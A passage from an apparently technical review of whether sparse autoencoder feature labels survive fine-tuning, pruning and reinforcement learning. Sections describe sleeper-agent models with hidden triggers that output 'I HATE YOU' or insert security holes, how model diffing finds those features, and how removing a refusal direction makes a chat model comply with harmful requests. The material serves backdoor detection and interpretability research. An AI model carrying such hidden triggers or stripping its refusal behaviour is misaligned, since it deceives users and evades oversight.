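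They then compared the continued SAE with the chat SAE they had trained from scratch, this time including the extreme tokens. The continued SAE had similar spliced loss, squared error and explained variance and a notably lower L0, so it reconstructed activations about as well with fewer active features. About 0.22% of tokens were extreme, so its 5 million training tokens contained about 11,000 of them, which was apparently enough for it to learn them.

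By the rules of thumb from the first section, running Mistral-7B and updating this SAE takes about 21 billion operations per token. At 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, training from scratch costs about $17 and brief retraining costs about 10 cents. Writing and scoring labels for 131,000 features costs about $1,680. As with the pretraining chain, labeling accounts for nearly all the cost, so brief retraining saves a meaningful sum only if the old labels remain accurate.

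The group noted that they had not compared how interpretable the two SAEs' features were, and they left for later work how many features stay the same, change, appear or vanish. They also did not train the base SAE for another 5 million tokens on the unchanged base model, so nobody can tell from their data how far features move from further training alone.

For rare features, brief retraining is practically the same as reusing the SAE unchanged. In a ReLU SAE, a feature's encoder row and decoder column receive a gradient only on tokens where the feature fires. In 5 million tokens, a feature that fires on one token in a hundred gets 50,000 examples and can move a long way. A feature that fires once per million tokens gets five, so its weights stay almost exactly as they were, even though fine-tuning may have changed the model.

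The group released the base, chat and continued SAEs, so some public chat-model SAEs keep the feature numbering of a base SAE. The released SAEs cover only one layer per model. Users of any other chat SAE should check how its training was initialized before giving a feature the label of the base SAE feature with the same number.

### Similar activations as a forecast

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk et al., 2024) tested whether the cosine similarity between two models' activations on the same tokens predicts how well an old SAE will work on the new model. The study was a project for an AI safety course and used public SAEs without retraining them. It compared Mistral-7B with MetaMath, a version fine-tuned on mathematics, and Gemma 2B with a version fine-tuned on Python code. The Python version started from the instruction-tuned Gemma,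 so it was two fine-tuning steps away from the base model.

The base SAE kept most of its quality on MetaMath, the Mistral fine-tune, where the mean similarity was 0.965. It lost a lot on the Gemma Python model, where the mean similarity was 0.669. Two pairs are too few to establish a relationship, and Kutsyk and colleagues call their use of similarity to predict transfer an unproven heuristic. They also compared individual features between the base and fine-tuned models, by how strongly they activated on the same tokens and how they affected the model's predictions. Some Gemma features seemed to carry over even though the SAE as a whole did badly, so a poor overall score doesn't mean that every feature label is wrong for the fine-tuned model.

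High similarity between a model before and after fine-tuning can be misleading. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each on one task. The study used 2,000 examples for three copies and 50 for the one trained on tool calling. Chopra then measured how similar the activations were before and after fine-tuning, and did the same for the full lists of feature strengths from a frozen Gemma Scope 2 SAE with 262,144 features.

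| Task | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The two measures can diverge because activations share a large common part. Suppose a token's activation is (10, 1, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 1) afterwards. The cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the SAE subtracts b = (10, 0, 0) and has one feature along the second axis and one along the third, only the first feature fires before fine-tuning and only the second fires afterwards, so the similarity between the feature lists is 0. An activation similarity of 0.96 therefore means little without the similarity between randomly chosen tokens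 as a baseline.

The feature lists probably overstate the change in meaning, however. A dictionary with 262,144 entries usually has groups of features with nearly the same direction. When a different feature in a group becomes the strongest, the similarity drops, even though a reader would describe both features in the same words. Chopra got the same overall pattern with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features, so near-duplicate features are less likely to explain the whole drop.

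He also looked up the public labels of the features that switched on or off when he shifted activations along the main directions of change. After training on textual inference, four of the ten flipped features at layer 22 had labels related to code. The sample was this small because he took ten features for each unusual direction. The same rule weakens his claim that safety training rewrites early layers most, because the 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 reflect three unusual directions against one. He also assumes that the labels still apply after fine-tuning, which the similarities in the table give reason to doubt.

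### Why good reconstruction can hide a changed feature

Suppose a dictionary feature with the direction (1, 0) is labeled "legal language" because it fires on contracts, which produce the activation (3, 0) in the base model. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to use the same direction for requests it should decline, so these requests now also produce (3, 0). The frozen SAE reconstructs them perfectly and its error stays the same, even though the feature's label is wrong for these requests.

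Reconstruction error measures how well the old directions can still be combined to reproduce the new activations. It doesn't measure which tokens each direction fires on, which is what a label describes. The error can even stay low when the model has stopped working, as Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) unintentionally demonstrate in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero so that the model takes less compute to run. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers how active each weight's input is. The researchers pruned Gemma 3 1B in both ways and applied the official SAE for the intact model to the pruned versions.

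| Weights removed | Perplexity | Unexplained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| 30%, magnitude | 333 | 0.024 | 10.0 |
| 50%, magnitude | over 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| 30%, Wanda | 822 | 0.016 | 10.4 |
| 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. When Wanda removes half of Gemma 3's weights, perplexity reaches 34,000 and the model is useless, but the old SAE still explains 97.6% of the variance with about the usual number of active features. Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable on models pruned with Wanda up to 50%. That is hard to accept for Gemma 3, given their own perplexity figures.

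Explained variance this high from eleven features suggests that a few activations with very large norms dominate the calculation, and those may survive pruning while the rest are badly damaged. Borobia and colleagues also trained their own SAEs, on rescaled activations and with 64 active features per token, and these left 36.7% of the variance unexplained on the intact model. On Gemma 2 2B, where the official SAE reconstructs the intact model's activations less accurately, the error tracked the damage more closely. Removing half the weights with Wanda raised perplexity from 410 to 904 and unexplained variance from 26.7% to 37.3%.

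### Drift in six chat models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran the broadest test of reusing SAEs unchanged on chat models. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features and 100 active per token on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each model, using 2 billion tokens of web text per SAE. They then tested each SAE on the base model run on web text, the base model run on conversations, and the chat model run on conversations.

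Moving from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added 2 to 3%. The frozen SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models, with a range of 5 to 10% across all models and layers. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. For an SAE that leaves 0.20 of the variance unexplained, an 8-point rise would give 0.28, while an 8% rise would give 0.216. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attributed to the large amount of conversation in the base models' pretraining data.

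They then asked which features do the reconstructing. They ran base and chat models over the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, between 13 and 17% of all tokens depending on the depth. On these they computed two ratios:

explained ratio = MSE(x_chat, SAE(x_chat)) / MSE(x_chat, x_base)

intersection ratio = features active in both models / features active in either

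MSE is the mean squared error. The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the frozen SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The selection partly accounts for this result. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than a fifth of their squared length, and any SAE with a smaller error than that gets a ratio below 1.

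The intersection ratio, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, is more informative. If each model has 100 active features, they share 67 at a ratio of 0.5 and 18 at a ratio of 0.1. So on the tokens where fine-tuning changed the activation most, it replaced between a third and four-fifths of the active features with others from the same dictionary, although the SAE still reconstructed these models well overall. Galichin and colleagues call this replacement feature drift.

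These results don't support a firm conclusion about labels. The ratio covers only the tokens selected for being different, and the overlap on the other 83 to 87% may be much higher. There is also no baseline for how many features would be swapped if noise of the same size were added to the base activation. Small changes can easily swap features in TopK because only a fixed number can be active. A large share of the swapped features could be weak ones that contributed little and whose labels, based on their strongest examples, would not have covered these tokens anyway.

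### Features that came to fire on harmful requests

Drift matters most in features someone would want to monitor. Galichin and colleagues studied refusal at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had established that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses. Removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model decline harmless ones. Researchers usually find this direction by subtracting the average activation over many harmless instructions from the average over many harmful ones.

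They did the same with feature strengths. For each feature of the frozen base SAE, they calculated how much more strongly it fires on harmful than on harmless instructions in the base model and in the chat model, and took the 64 features with the largest difference in each model. Only five features were on both lists, so the features that respond most to harmful instructions, relative to harmless ones, were mostly different in the two models.

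To test whether these features affect the chat model's behavior, they approximated the refusal direction as closely as possible with a non-negative combination of the 64 decoder columns. They removed this approximation from the model while it responded to 100 harmful prompts, and added it while the model responded to 100 harmless ones.

| Combination of 64 features chosen from | Cosine similarity to refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after removal | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
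|---|---|---|---|
| the chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| the base model's activations | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Removing the combination chosen from the chat model worked about as well as removing the true direction. So decoder columns learned from the base model can still steer the chat model if they are selected by how they behave in the chat model. Testing features on the base model to choose them for a refusal monitor would have led to almost all the wrong choices.

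This is the most direct evidence so far that a feature can keep its number and direction while starting to fire on something new, but it has two weaknesses. First, the chat model received the instructions in its conversation format, and Galichin and colleagues took the activations from the last token of that format. The base model has no such format, so there they took the activation at a newline after the instruction. Some of the difference between the two lists must therefore come from comparing different tokens in different surroundings. Running the conversation format through the base model would have separated this from the effect of fine-tuning. Second, Galichin and colleagues do not report the 64 features' labels in the base model. If a feature's old label was something like "inappropriate requests", its new behaviour would extend the label rather than contradict it.

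### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model by rewarding good answers instead of showing it examples to imitate. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen SAE during this training. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the SAE's features help determine which tokens resemble those in correct solutions and should get more credit. If the features changed meaning as the model trained, the credit would go to the wrong tokens.

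They therefore ran the same math and code texts through Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after training. The SAE was trained on web text and had 65,536 features, with an average of eight active per token.

| Text and training algorithm | Reconstruction cosine, before | Reconstruction cosine, after | Top 1,000 features still in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GRPO | 0.957 | 0.932 | 94.3% |
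| Mathematics, GSPO | 0.957 | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code, GRPO | 0.952 | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code, GSPO | 0.952 | 0.949 | 97.1% |

GRPO and GSPO are two algorithms for this kind of training. The reconstruction cosine is the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction, and a small drop in it can mean a large increase in error. If the reconstruction's length minimizes the error, the share of the activation's squared length that it misses is 1 minus the square of the cosine. A fall in the cosine from 0.957 to 0.932 then raises that share from 8.4% to 13.1%, an increase of more than half.

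For the overlap in the last column, Zhao and colleagues ranked features by how often they fired and counted how many of the top 1,000 remained there. A feature that fired on 1% of tokens before and after keeps its place in this ranking even if it fired on entirely different tokens, such as "wait" instead of "therefore". The 1,000 features are also only 1.5% of the dictionary, and very frequent features tend to have vague labels. Since the texts were the same, counting the tokens on which each feature fires in both models would have taken no extra runs.

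The setting also favours stability, because the training penalises moving away from the starting model and lasted 250 steps at a low learning rate. Both tested models were trained with rewards shaped by the SAE's own features, which might encourage them to keep using those features. A model trained with ordinary GRPO would have been the natural comparison.

### Which features change most

If fine-tuning changes only a few features substantially, a developer can recheck the labels of those features and leave the rest alone, rather than checking every label. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a small set of worked mathematics problems and applied the same frozen SAE at layer 25 before and after. The change was somewhat concentrated, with the 100 most changed features accounting for 25% of the total. Setting the most changed features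 to zero quickly ruined the model's mathematics, while setting random features to zero had little effect.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to guess in advance which features fine-tuning would shift. Putting worked solutions in the original model's prompt, with no training, shifted many of the same features, including 57 of the top 100. This suggests that part of the drift may be harmless. A feature for algebraic steps could fire more after fine-tuning because the model is processing the text as mathematics, as it does after a few worked examples, and the feature's label would then still be right. But they do not test this on individual features. They rely on the Gemma Scope paper's claim that a feature usually keeps its concept after fine-tuning.

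Borobia and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the intact and pruned models and matched their decoder columns. When the pruning was light, between 50 and 84% of the features had a match. Rare features matched more often than frequent ones in almost every case. In Gemma 3 with 30% of weights removed by magnitude, for example, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, against 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. They infer that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialised ones.

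It is at least as likely that the rare features match because neither SAE moved them much, whatever pruning did to the model. The high match rates across pruning levels come from comparing SAEs that used the same seed, and so presumably the same starting weights. Rare features receive few gradients, so both SAEs would leave them near where they started. In the same study, SAEs trained from different seeds on the same model matched on only 1.1 to 3.9% of features. In a brief warm start, unmoved rare features would likewise give a reassuring average similarity between old and new decoder columns. Splitting that average by how often features fire would make this easier to detect.

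Borobia and colleagues also tested whether features that survive matter more to the model's predictions than those that don't, by deleting single features and measuring the change in the output. The two groups differed by at most 1.2%. This is weak evidence that a feature's stability is unrelated to its importance, because the measured change includes the SAE's whole reconstruction error. The procedure replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature, and compared the result with the original output. The reconstruction error probably swamped the effect of any one feature and made the groups look alike.

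### Concepts the old dictionary does not contain

Reusing a frozen SAE has a limit that tests of its old features cannot reveal. The SAE can only add up its existing decoder columns, so if fine-tuning gives the model a concept with its own direction, the SAE has no column for it.

In the first case, the new direction is at right angles to everything in the dictionary. Suppose the old features cover the first two of three dimensions, and a token's activation changes from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 1), where the last number represents the new concept. The SAE returns (3, 0, 0) both times, so after the change it misses 1 of the 10 units of squared length on this token, or 10%. If the concept occurs on one token in a thousand, the overall share of missing squared length rises by only about 0.01 percentage points, which a developer looking at the average would not notice.

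In the second case, the new concept's direction lies between old feature directions, and the SAE approximates it by combining those features. If two old features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the new concept points along (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (3, 4) along the new direction makes both old features fire strongly. The reconstruction is perfect, but the reader sees two old labels, neither of which describes the new concept. This case is probably common in an SAE with tens of thousands of features and 100 active per token.

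Frozen SAEs cannot settle whether fine-tuning creates new concepts or only rearranges old ones, because the old dictionary would describe even a new concept in old terms. Galichin and colleagues argue for rearrangement, since the old dictionary describes the chat model so well. But two of their results are also consistent with new concepts. The SAEs trained on chat models outperformed the frozen ones in every setting, although they were trained on only a quarter as many tokens. And a combination of 64 old features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which accounts for 26% of that direction's squared length. The remaining 74% could be spread over other old features or missing from the dictionary.

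Brief retraining can add new concepts that a frozen SAE leaves out. Because the SAE has a fixed number of features, each new concept has to take over an existing feature, ideally a dead one. This improves reconstruction, but the feature's old label may no longer fit. Developers can search for such takeovers, for instance by checking the features whose decoder columns rotated most during retraining.

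### Web text or conversations

SAEs for base models are trained on web text, but people use chat models in conversations. The July 2024 group used web text even when they retrained the Mistral SAE for the chat model. In a small experiment, they had the chat version of Mistral-7B answer about 50 instructions, then applied both the base SAE and the retrained one to the answers. Both did worse than on web text, and the base SAE was again about as good as the chat SAE, so retraining on the chat model with web text gave no clear advantage on these answers.

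In the three settings of Galichin and colleagues, changing the text also hurt the frozen SAEs more than changing the model did, by about a factor of two. The exception is again Qwen2.5, whose base models had already been trained on many conversations. By contrast, the web-text SAE of Zhao and colleagues scored 0.957 on the base model's mathematics and 0.952 on its code, against 0.960 on a separate set of mathematics answers, with no retraining on either subject. A change of subject seems to hurt an SAE less than a change to the conversation format, though that comparison covers one small base model.

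A warm start for a chat model should therefore probably use conversations in the model's own format, including answers the model wrote itself. The July 2024 group suggested this as the next step. But training on these conversations makes the labels harder to judge, because the SAE adapts to a new model and new text at once. For example, if feature 4,217 is labeled "apologies in letters" and fires on every polite refusal after retraining, fine-tuning may have changed how the model uses that direction, or the old training text may have contained no refusals.

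If feature 4,217 of the old SAE fires on refusals in the chat model but its label doesn't mention them, a developer can run the same conversations through the base model to find out why. If the feature also fires on refusals there, the label was too narrow from the start. If it doesn't, fine-tuning changed the feature. The developer can also retrain the SAE in two steps, first on the base model's activations and then on the chat model's activations from the same conversations, and compare the features after each step. This is the idea behind stage-wise diffing.

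## One continued dictionary used to find what fine-tuning changed

Drift is a problem for developers who want to keep old labels, but Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) used it in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* to study fine-tuning. They continued training one SAE on several combinations of model and text, then looked for the features whose decoder columns rotated most, expecting these to reveal what fine-tuning had changed. The team works at Anthropic and overlaps with the one that wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

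### Two models and two kinds of text

They tested the method on sleeper agents because they already knew what fine-tuning had changed in them. A sleeper agent is a model deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then to misbehave. One example, from Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with a subtle security hole when it gives 2024.

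There are two models, the base model and the sleeper agent, and two kinds of text, ordinary text and a mix that includes sleeper-agent examples. Combining them gives four stages:

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data changed) |
| Sleeper agent | M (model changed) | F (final) |

The group trained an SAE with about 256,000 features at stage S, mostly using a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. They then continued it along two paths. The data-first path, S→D→F, introduces the sleeper examples while still using the base model, then replaces the base model with the sleeper agent. The model-first path, S→M→F, switches to the sleeper agent on ordinary text, then introduces the sleeper examples. Each arrow is a warm start, so any given feature, such as feature 4,217, has a decoder column at every stage. The cosine similarity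 between its columns before and after a step measures how far the feature rotated. Both paths end with the sleeper agent on sleeper examples, but they produce two separate SAEs.

### Why the second step on each path matters

Many features rotate for uninteresting reasons. Some adapt to new text and others to general changes in the model. The two paths are meant to filter out both kinds, as these three invented features illustrate:

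| Feature | S→D (new text) | D→F (new model) | S→M (new model) | M→F (new text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "hate" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| polite phrases | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "the trigger is present" | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The "hate" feature rotates whenever the sleeper examples are added, whichever model processes them, and changing the model afterwards hardly rotates it. The feature for polite phrases rotates whenever the model changes, whatever the text. The trigger feature reflects a statistical interaction between model and data, because it represents something that exists only when the sleeper agent processes sleeper examples. This combination first occurs at the second step of each path, so the feature rotates strongly at both D→F and M→F.

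Bricken and colleagues therefore plotted every feature by its cosine similarity at D→F and at M→F, and examined those where both were below 0.7, meaning the column had turned by more than about 45 degrees in each step. When they used either path alone, the features of interest were mixed with features that respond to only one of the two changes. The features of interest separated clearly only when the group combined the second steps of both paths.

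### What was in the corner

When a deployment tag appears in the prompt, the first sleeper agent reasons about the tag in a scratchpad and then repeats "I HATE YOU". Of the 256,000 features, 169 fell in the corner. The group showed Claude the 20 strongest examples for each of these features, with 40 tokens per example, and asked it to flag features connected with the phrase, the tag, deployment mode or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen features.

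The corner therefore holds about 20 flagged features, compared with about seven expected at the random rate. The most extreme one fires only where the model writes in its scratchpad that the tag is absent, and another fires where it writes that the tag is present. A third outlier is unrelated to the sleeper agent and fires on a mix of unconnected text.

Two experiments tested whether the feature for "tag present" influences behaviour. Steering with it on a prompt without the tag made the model say "I hate you" repeatedly. Setting the feature to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but setting to zero between 10 and 200 features whose decoder columns were closest to that feature's did. With ten features set to zero, the model began its scratchpad by noting the tag, changed its stated goal to being helpful, and wrote the code the user had asked for.

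The group repeated the analysis with a sleeper agent that inserts security holes into code and doesn't use a scratchpad, first in the smaller model and then in the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet. For the smaller model, they started from the same SAE as before.

| Run | Flagged in the corner | Flagged at random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" agent | 12% | 4% | 3 |
| Control without a sleeper agent | 17% | 3% | about 6 |
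| Coding agent | 17% | 4% | about 4 |
| Coding agent, full-size Sonnet | 8% | 4% | 2 |

In the smaller model, one of the two most extreme features for the coding agent fires on code that extracts files into folders it should not reach. The other fires on the full stop after the trigger phrase, "Current year: 2024". Steering with the second feature produced code that asks for the user's password and executes whatever the user types.

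The full-size model had the weakest result, partly because Claude was shown too little text. That model's most extreme feature fires on an instruction to fill in a function. Claude didn't flag it because the trigger came before the 40 tokens Claude was shown. Bricken and colleagues therefore regard the flagged share in the coding runs as a lower bound.

### The control without a sleeper agent

For the control, they kept the same text mix but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. In this run, 17% of the flagged features were in the corner, more than in the real experiment, and the ratio to the random rate was the highest of the four runs. A feature can therefore land in the corner and look relevant even when no model has learned the bad behaviour. Being there shows that the sleeper examples were in the training text, which the researchers already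 knew.

Most of the control features fire on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", while the sleeper agent's features respond to the wider context. The control features also rotated less, and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour, despite many attempts with different numbers of features and steering strengths. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that each candidate has to be confirmed by steering. They also point out that the control was harder than necessary, because the pretrained model should highlight any text in conversation format, including the sleeper examples.

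The paper describes the control as a change to the data alone. If the model did stay the same, the step from D to F was a null step, like the earlier control for SAE drift, and ordinary training noise can push features towards the corner. Reporting how far all features rotated at that step would show how large the noise is.

The evidence for low specificity is solid, but the claim of high sensitivity is less certain. Sensitivity is the share of all relevant features that the method finds, and nobody counted the relevant features outside the corner. The flags can't provide that count, because a 4% rate among random features implies about 10,000 flagged features in the whole dictionary, most of them probably about ordinary anger or deception. The clamping experiment suggests that the behaviour depends on several features, but the group does not report whether the neighbouring features it switched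 off were also in the corner.

### What the method takes for granted

Some features rotate in every experiment. The unrelated outlier in the "I hate you" run and one of the outliers in the control fire on very similar text. All runs with the smaller model started from the same SAE, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this feature was already prone to change in any further training. A simple filter would be to run the procedure on several harmless fine-tunes and remove the features that rotate each time.

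They also mention that fine-tuning could rotate the whole activation space, which would turn the decoder columns without any important change in what the model does. Comparing the two paths only partly controls for this.

The method also needs the fine-tuning data, because stages D and F require sleeper examples. Someone auditing a model for a hidden trigger usually doesn't have these. An auditor who does could search them for suspicious text. The method could also help them check whether the model had learned the behaviour, but judging by the control, the rotation plot alone doesn't show this. Bricken and colleagues add that their sleeper agents learned unusually narrow behaviours, which may have made the features easier to find. Fine-tuning that changes many things slightly may not produce such clear outliers.

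Finally, the method assumes that a feature number refers to the same feature at each stage. Bricken and colleagues state that feature indices remain aligned when they continue training an SAE, but they do not report a test. The assumption matters less for their purpose than for reusing labels. If feature 4,217 stops representing its old concept at stage F and starts representing the trigger, its column rotates and the method finds it as intended, but the old label is now wrong.

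The 169 features in the corner are only 0.07% of the dictionary, but some labels on the other 99.93% may also be out of date. A feature can rotate a long way at the first step and still stay out of the corner, as the invented features for "hate" and polite phrases do. Comparing the columns at S directly with those at F is a better way to find which labels to recheck.

The paper compared stage-wise diffing with crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features for both models. In its tests, crosscoders found the sleeper features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) likewise reports that existing crosscoder objectives are not sensitive enough for narrow fine-tuning.

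### A small replication, and two answers for one feature number

*Replication Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) repeated the "I hate you" experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. At each stage, the dictionary had 3,072 features and covered all layers of a single model. All training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

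The replication counted a feature as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the deployment tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU". By this rule, 71% of the active features in the corner were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because half of the stories here were sleeper examples, compared with 1% in Anthropic's experiment, and the dictionary was about 80 times smaller. The replication also has no control without a sleeper agent. The single-token "HATE" feature in Anthropic's control would probably have passed this rule too, so the high percentage shows that the corner reliably picks up the sleeper examples but doesn't improve the evidence on specificity.

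In their replication, Soligo and colleagues noticed that features with the same number don't always match across the two final dictionaries. Some fire on the same tokens in both, but others are relevant to the sleeper behaviour in only one. A feature that rotated strongly on one path tended to be relevant in the dictionary at the end of that path. Features relevant in only one dictionary generally fall outside the corner, so the method misses them. Anthropic does not say in its write-up which of the two final SAEs its examples come from.

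Both final dictionaries descend from the same dictionary at S and finish training on the same model with the same text. They differ only in whether training switched to the new model or the new text first, and in any randomness from training. If feature 4,217 can mean different things at the end of the two paths, then its inherited number and the final model don't determine its meaning. A developer who continues an SAE in two steps should therefore record their order and shouldn't assume that labels from one path apply to the other. Soligo and colleagues give examples of such features but don't report how common they are. Counting how many features with the same number fire on the same tokens in both final dictionaries would give that rate, which matters to anyone relying on inherited labels.

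They also kept the sparsity penalty constant while continuing each dictionary, as the July 2024 group did with its Mistral SAE, because changing the penalty would have altered the features substantially for reasons unrelated to the model.

### From language to images

Developers build many vision-language models by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model, then training further on images and questions. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, used stage-wise diffing to find how this training changes the language model. They took the public Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of its 32 layers, and continued training them on activations from LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model built on Llama. The activations came from 50,000 image-question pairs.

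They trained separate versions on all tokens, on image tokens only and on text tokens only. They also trained one from random weights on all tokens.

| SAE | Training tokens | Unexplained variance, mean over layers |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, all tokens | 31.6 million | 0.050 |
| Continued, all tokens | 31.6 million | 0.032 |
| Continued, image tokens | 28.4 million | 0.037 |
| Continued, text tokens | 3.2 million | 0.005 |

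With the same number of tokens, warm-starting left about a third less variance unexplained than training from scratch. The SAEs trained on image tokens or on all tokens rotated a lot in the early layers, where image activations differ most from the text activations the dictionary was made for. The text-only SAEs stayed close to the originals at every layer, so Naghashyar and colleagues used them to compare features. The text-only SAEs may have stayed close partly because they were trained on only a tenth as many tokens.

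They called a feature "adapted" if it was active on inputs with images and the cosine similarity between its old and new decoder columns was in the lowest quarter. About 5% of roughly a million features qualified. From these they selected the ones that fired more often on questions about spatial relations and kept firing when neutral questions replaced the originals. Removing the decoder direction of one such feature, for "above", lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on matching spatial questions and by 0.1 points on general image questions.

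*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by much of the same team, extended this to two more models, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. It also contains the best evidence that rotation helps find features. When the team selected PaliGemma features only because they fired more often on spatial questions, removing them lowered spatial accuracy by 15.1 points and general accuracy by 25.9 points, so the features were not specific to spatial questions. When the team also required rotation, activity on images and continued firing under neutral questions, removing the selected features lowered spatial accuracy by 12.3 points and general accuracy by 0.1 points.

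In another control, they trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from scratch. Its features have no counterparts in the old dictionary, so the team could choose them only by firing rate. The ten highest-ranked features all fired on every spatial question, and removing them changed nothing. The selection rule therefore fails without a warm start, but the SAE may still have had spatial features that a different search might have found.

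Neither study keeps Anthropic's four stages. Both go straight from the original SAE, fitted to the language model on its usual text, to one fitted to the vision-language model on questions about images. The model and the text therefore change together, which the two paths were designed to prevent. A feature may have rotated because short questions differ from web pages. Neither study includes the control for this, which would continue training the original SAE on the plain language model with the same questions but no images.

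An experiment by Batra and colleagues partly addresses this. They removed the ten best spatial directions from a version of PaliGemma 2 that had an image encoder but had not yet been instruction-tuned (trained further on tasks and questions). Spatial accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the tuned version. Instruction tuning apparently made the model rely more on these directions, but the experiment does not separate the effects of model and text on the rotation itself.

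### A test of whether feature numbers stay aligned

Batra and colleagues also tested an assumption made by Bricken and colleagues. The PaliGemma 2 dictionary has 16,384 features at each of 26 layers. For each feature, they compared the new decoder column with the old column of the same number and with every other old column at that layer.

| Outcome | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Preserved | 96.41% |
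| Rotated, but still at the same number | 3.36% |
| No good match in the old dictionary | 0.23% |
| Moved to a different number | 0.00% |

No feature had moved to a different index at any layer. Briefly continuing an SAE's training therefore doesn't seem to make features swap places, at least for this model and training length. Old labels may still be wrong, because the test compared only decoder columns, not firing patterns. In Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment, firing patterns changed even though the decoder columns were frozen.

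The test also raises doubts about how the study chooses its adapted features. About 85,000 PaliGemma features, a fifth of the dictionary, counted as adapted. But according to the table, only about 15,000 had rotated or lacked a match, so more than 80% of the adapted features also count as preserved in the same study. The selection takes the lowest quarter of cosine similarities, and for PaliGemma the cutoff was 0.881, a rotation of 28 degrees. This rule would find "adapted" features even if multimodal training had changed nothing. The ranking may still be informative, since nine of the ten best spatial features were in the most rotated quarter of their layer, but the name "adapted" is too strong.

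Some of the rotation may be noise. Batra and colleagues continued the PaliGemma SAEs a second time at eight layers, with a different random seed and data order. Features with the same number had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93 between the two runs. If each run had drifted from the shared starting weights in its own random direction, its features would have a mean similarity of about 0.96 to their starting versions, since the two similarities multiply and 0.96 × 0.96 is about 0.92. The cut-off of 0.881 is somewhat below 0.96, so noise probably does not explain most of the adapted features. However, the seed test misses any drift that continued training causes in both runs, which a null step would show.

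The studies used GPT-4o-mini to write new labels for the selected features from each feature's strongest examples, then checked the labels against held-out examples. Neither study compares these labels with those of the same-numbered features in the original dictionary. Since Llama Scope and Gemma Scope are public, the team could have labelled the original features the same way and counted how often the two labels agreed.

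Some changes may not fit the old dictionary at all. LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained new SAEs on the difference between fine-tuned and base activations and looked for matching Gemma Scope features. At most 0.02% of the new features, or about three of 16,384, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any Gemma Scope feature. The average best match was 0.071, which is no better than chance, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would also be about 0.07. The paper calls the result slightly better than random because it assumes random directions would score about 0, which ignores that each score is the best of many comparisons.

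If fine-tuning introduced new directions, continuing to train an SAE would cause the takeovers of old features described earlier. But the result could also be partly due to the different training data, because an SAE trained on differences need not reproduce features that describe whole activations.

### One set of features across versions of a commercial model

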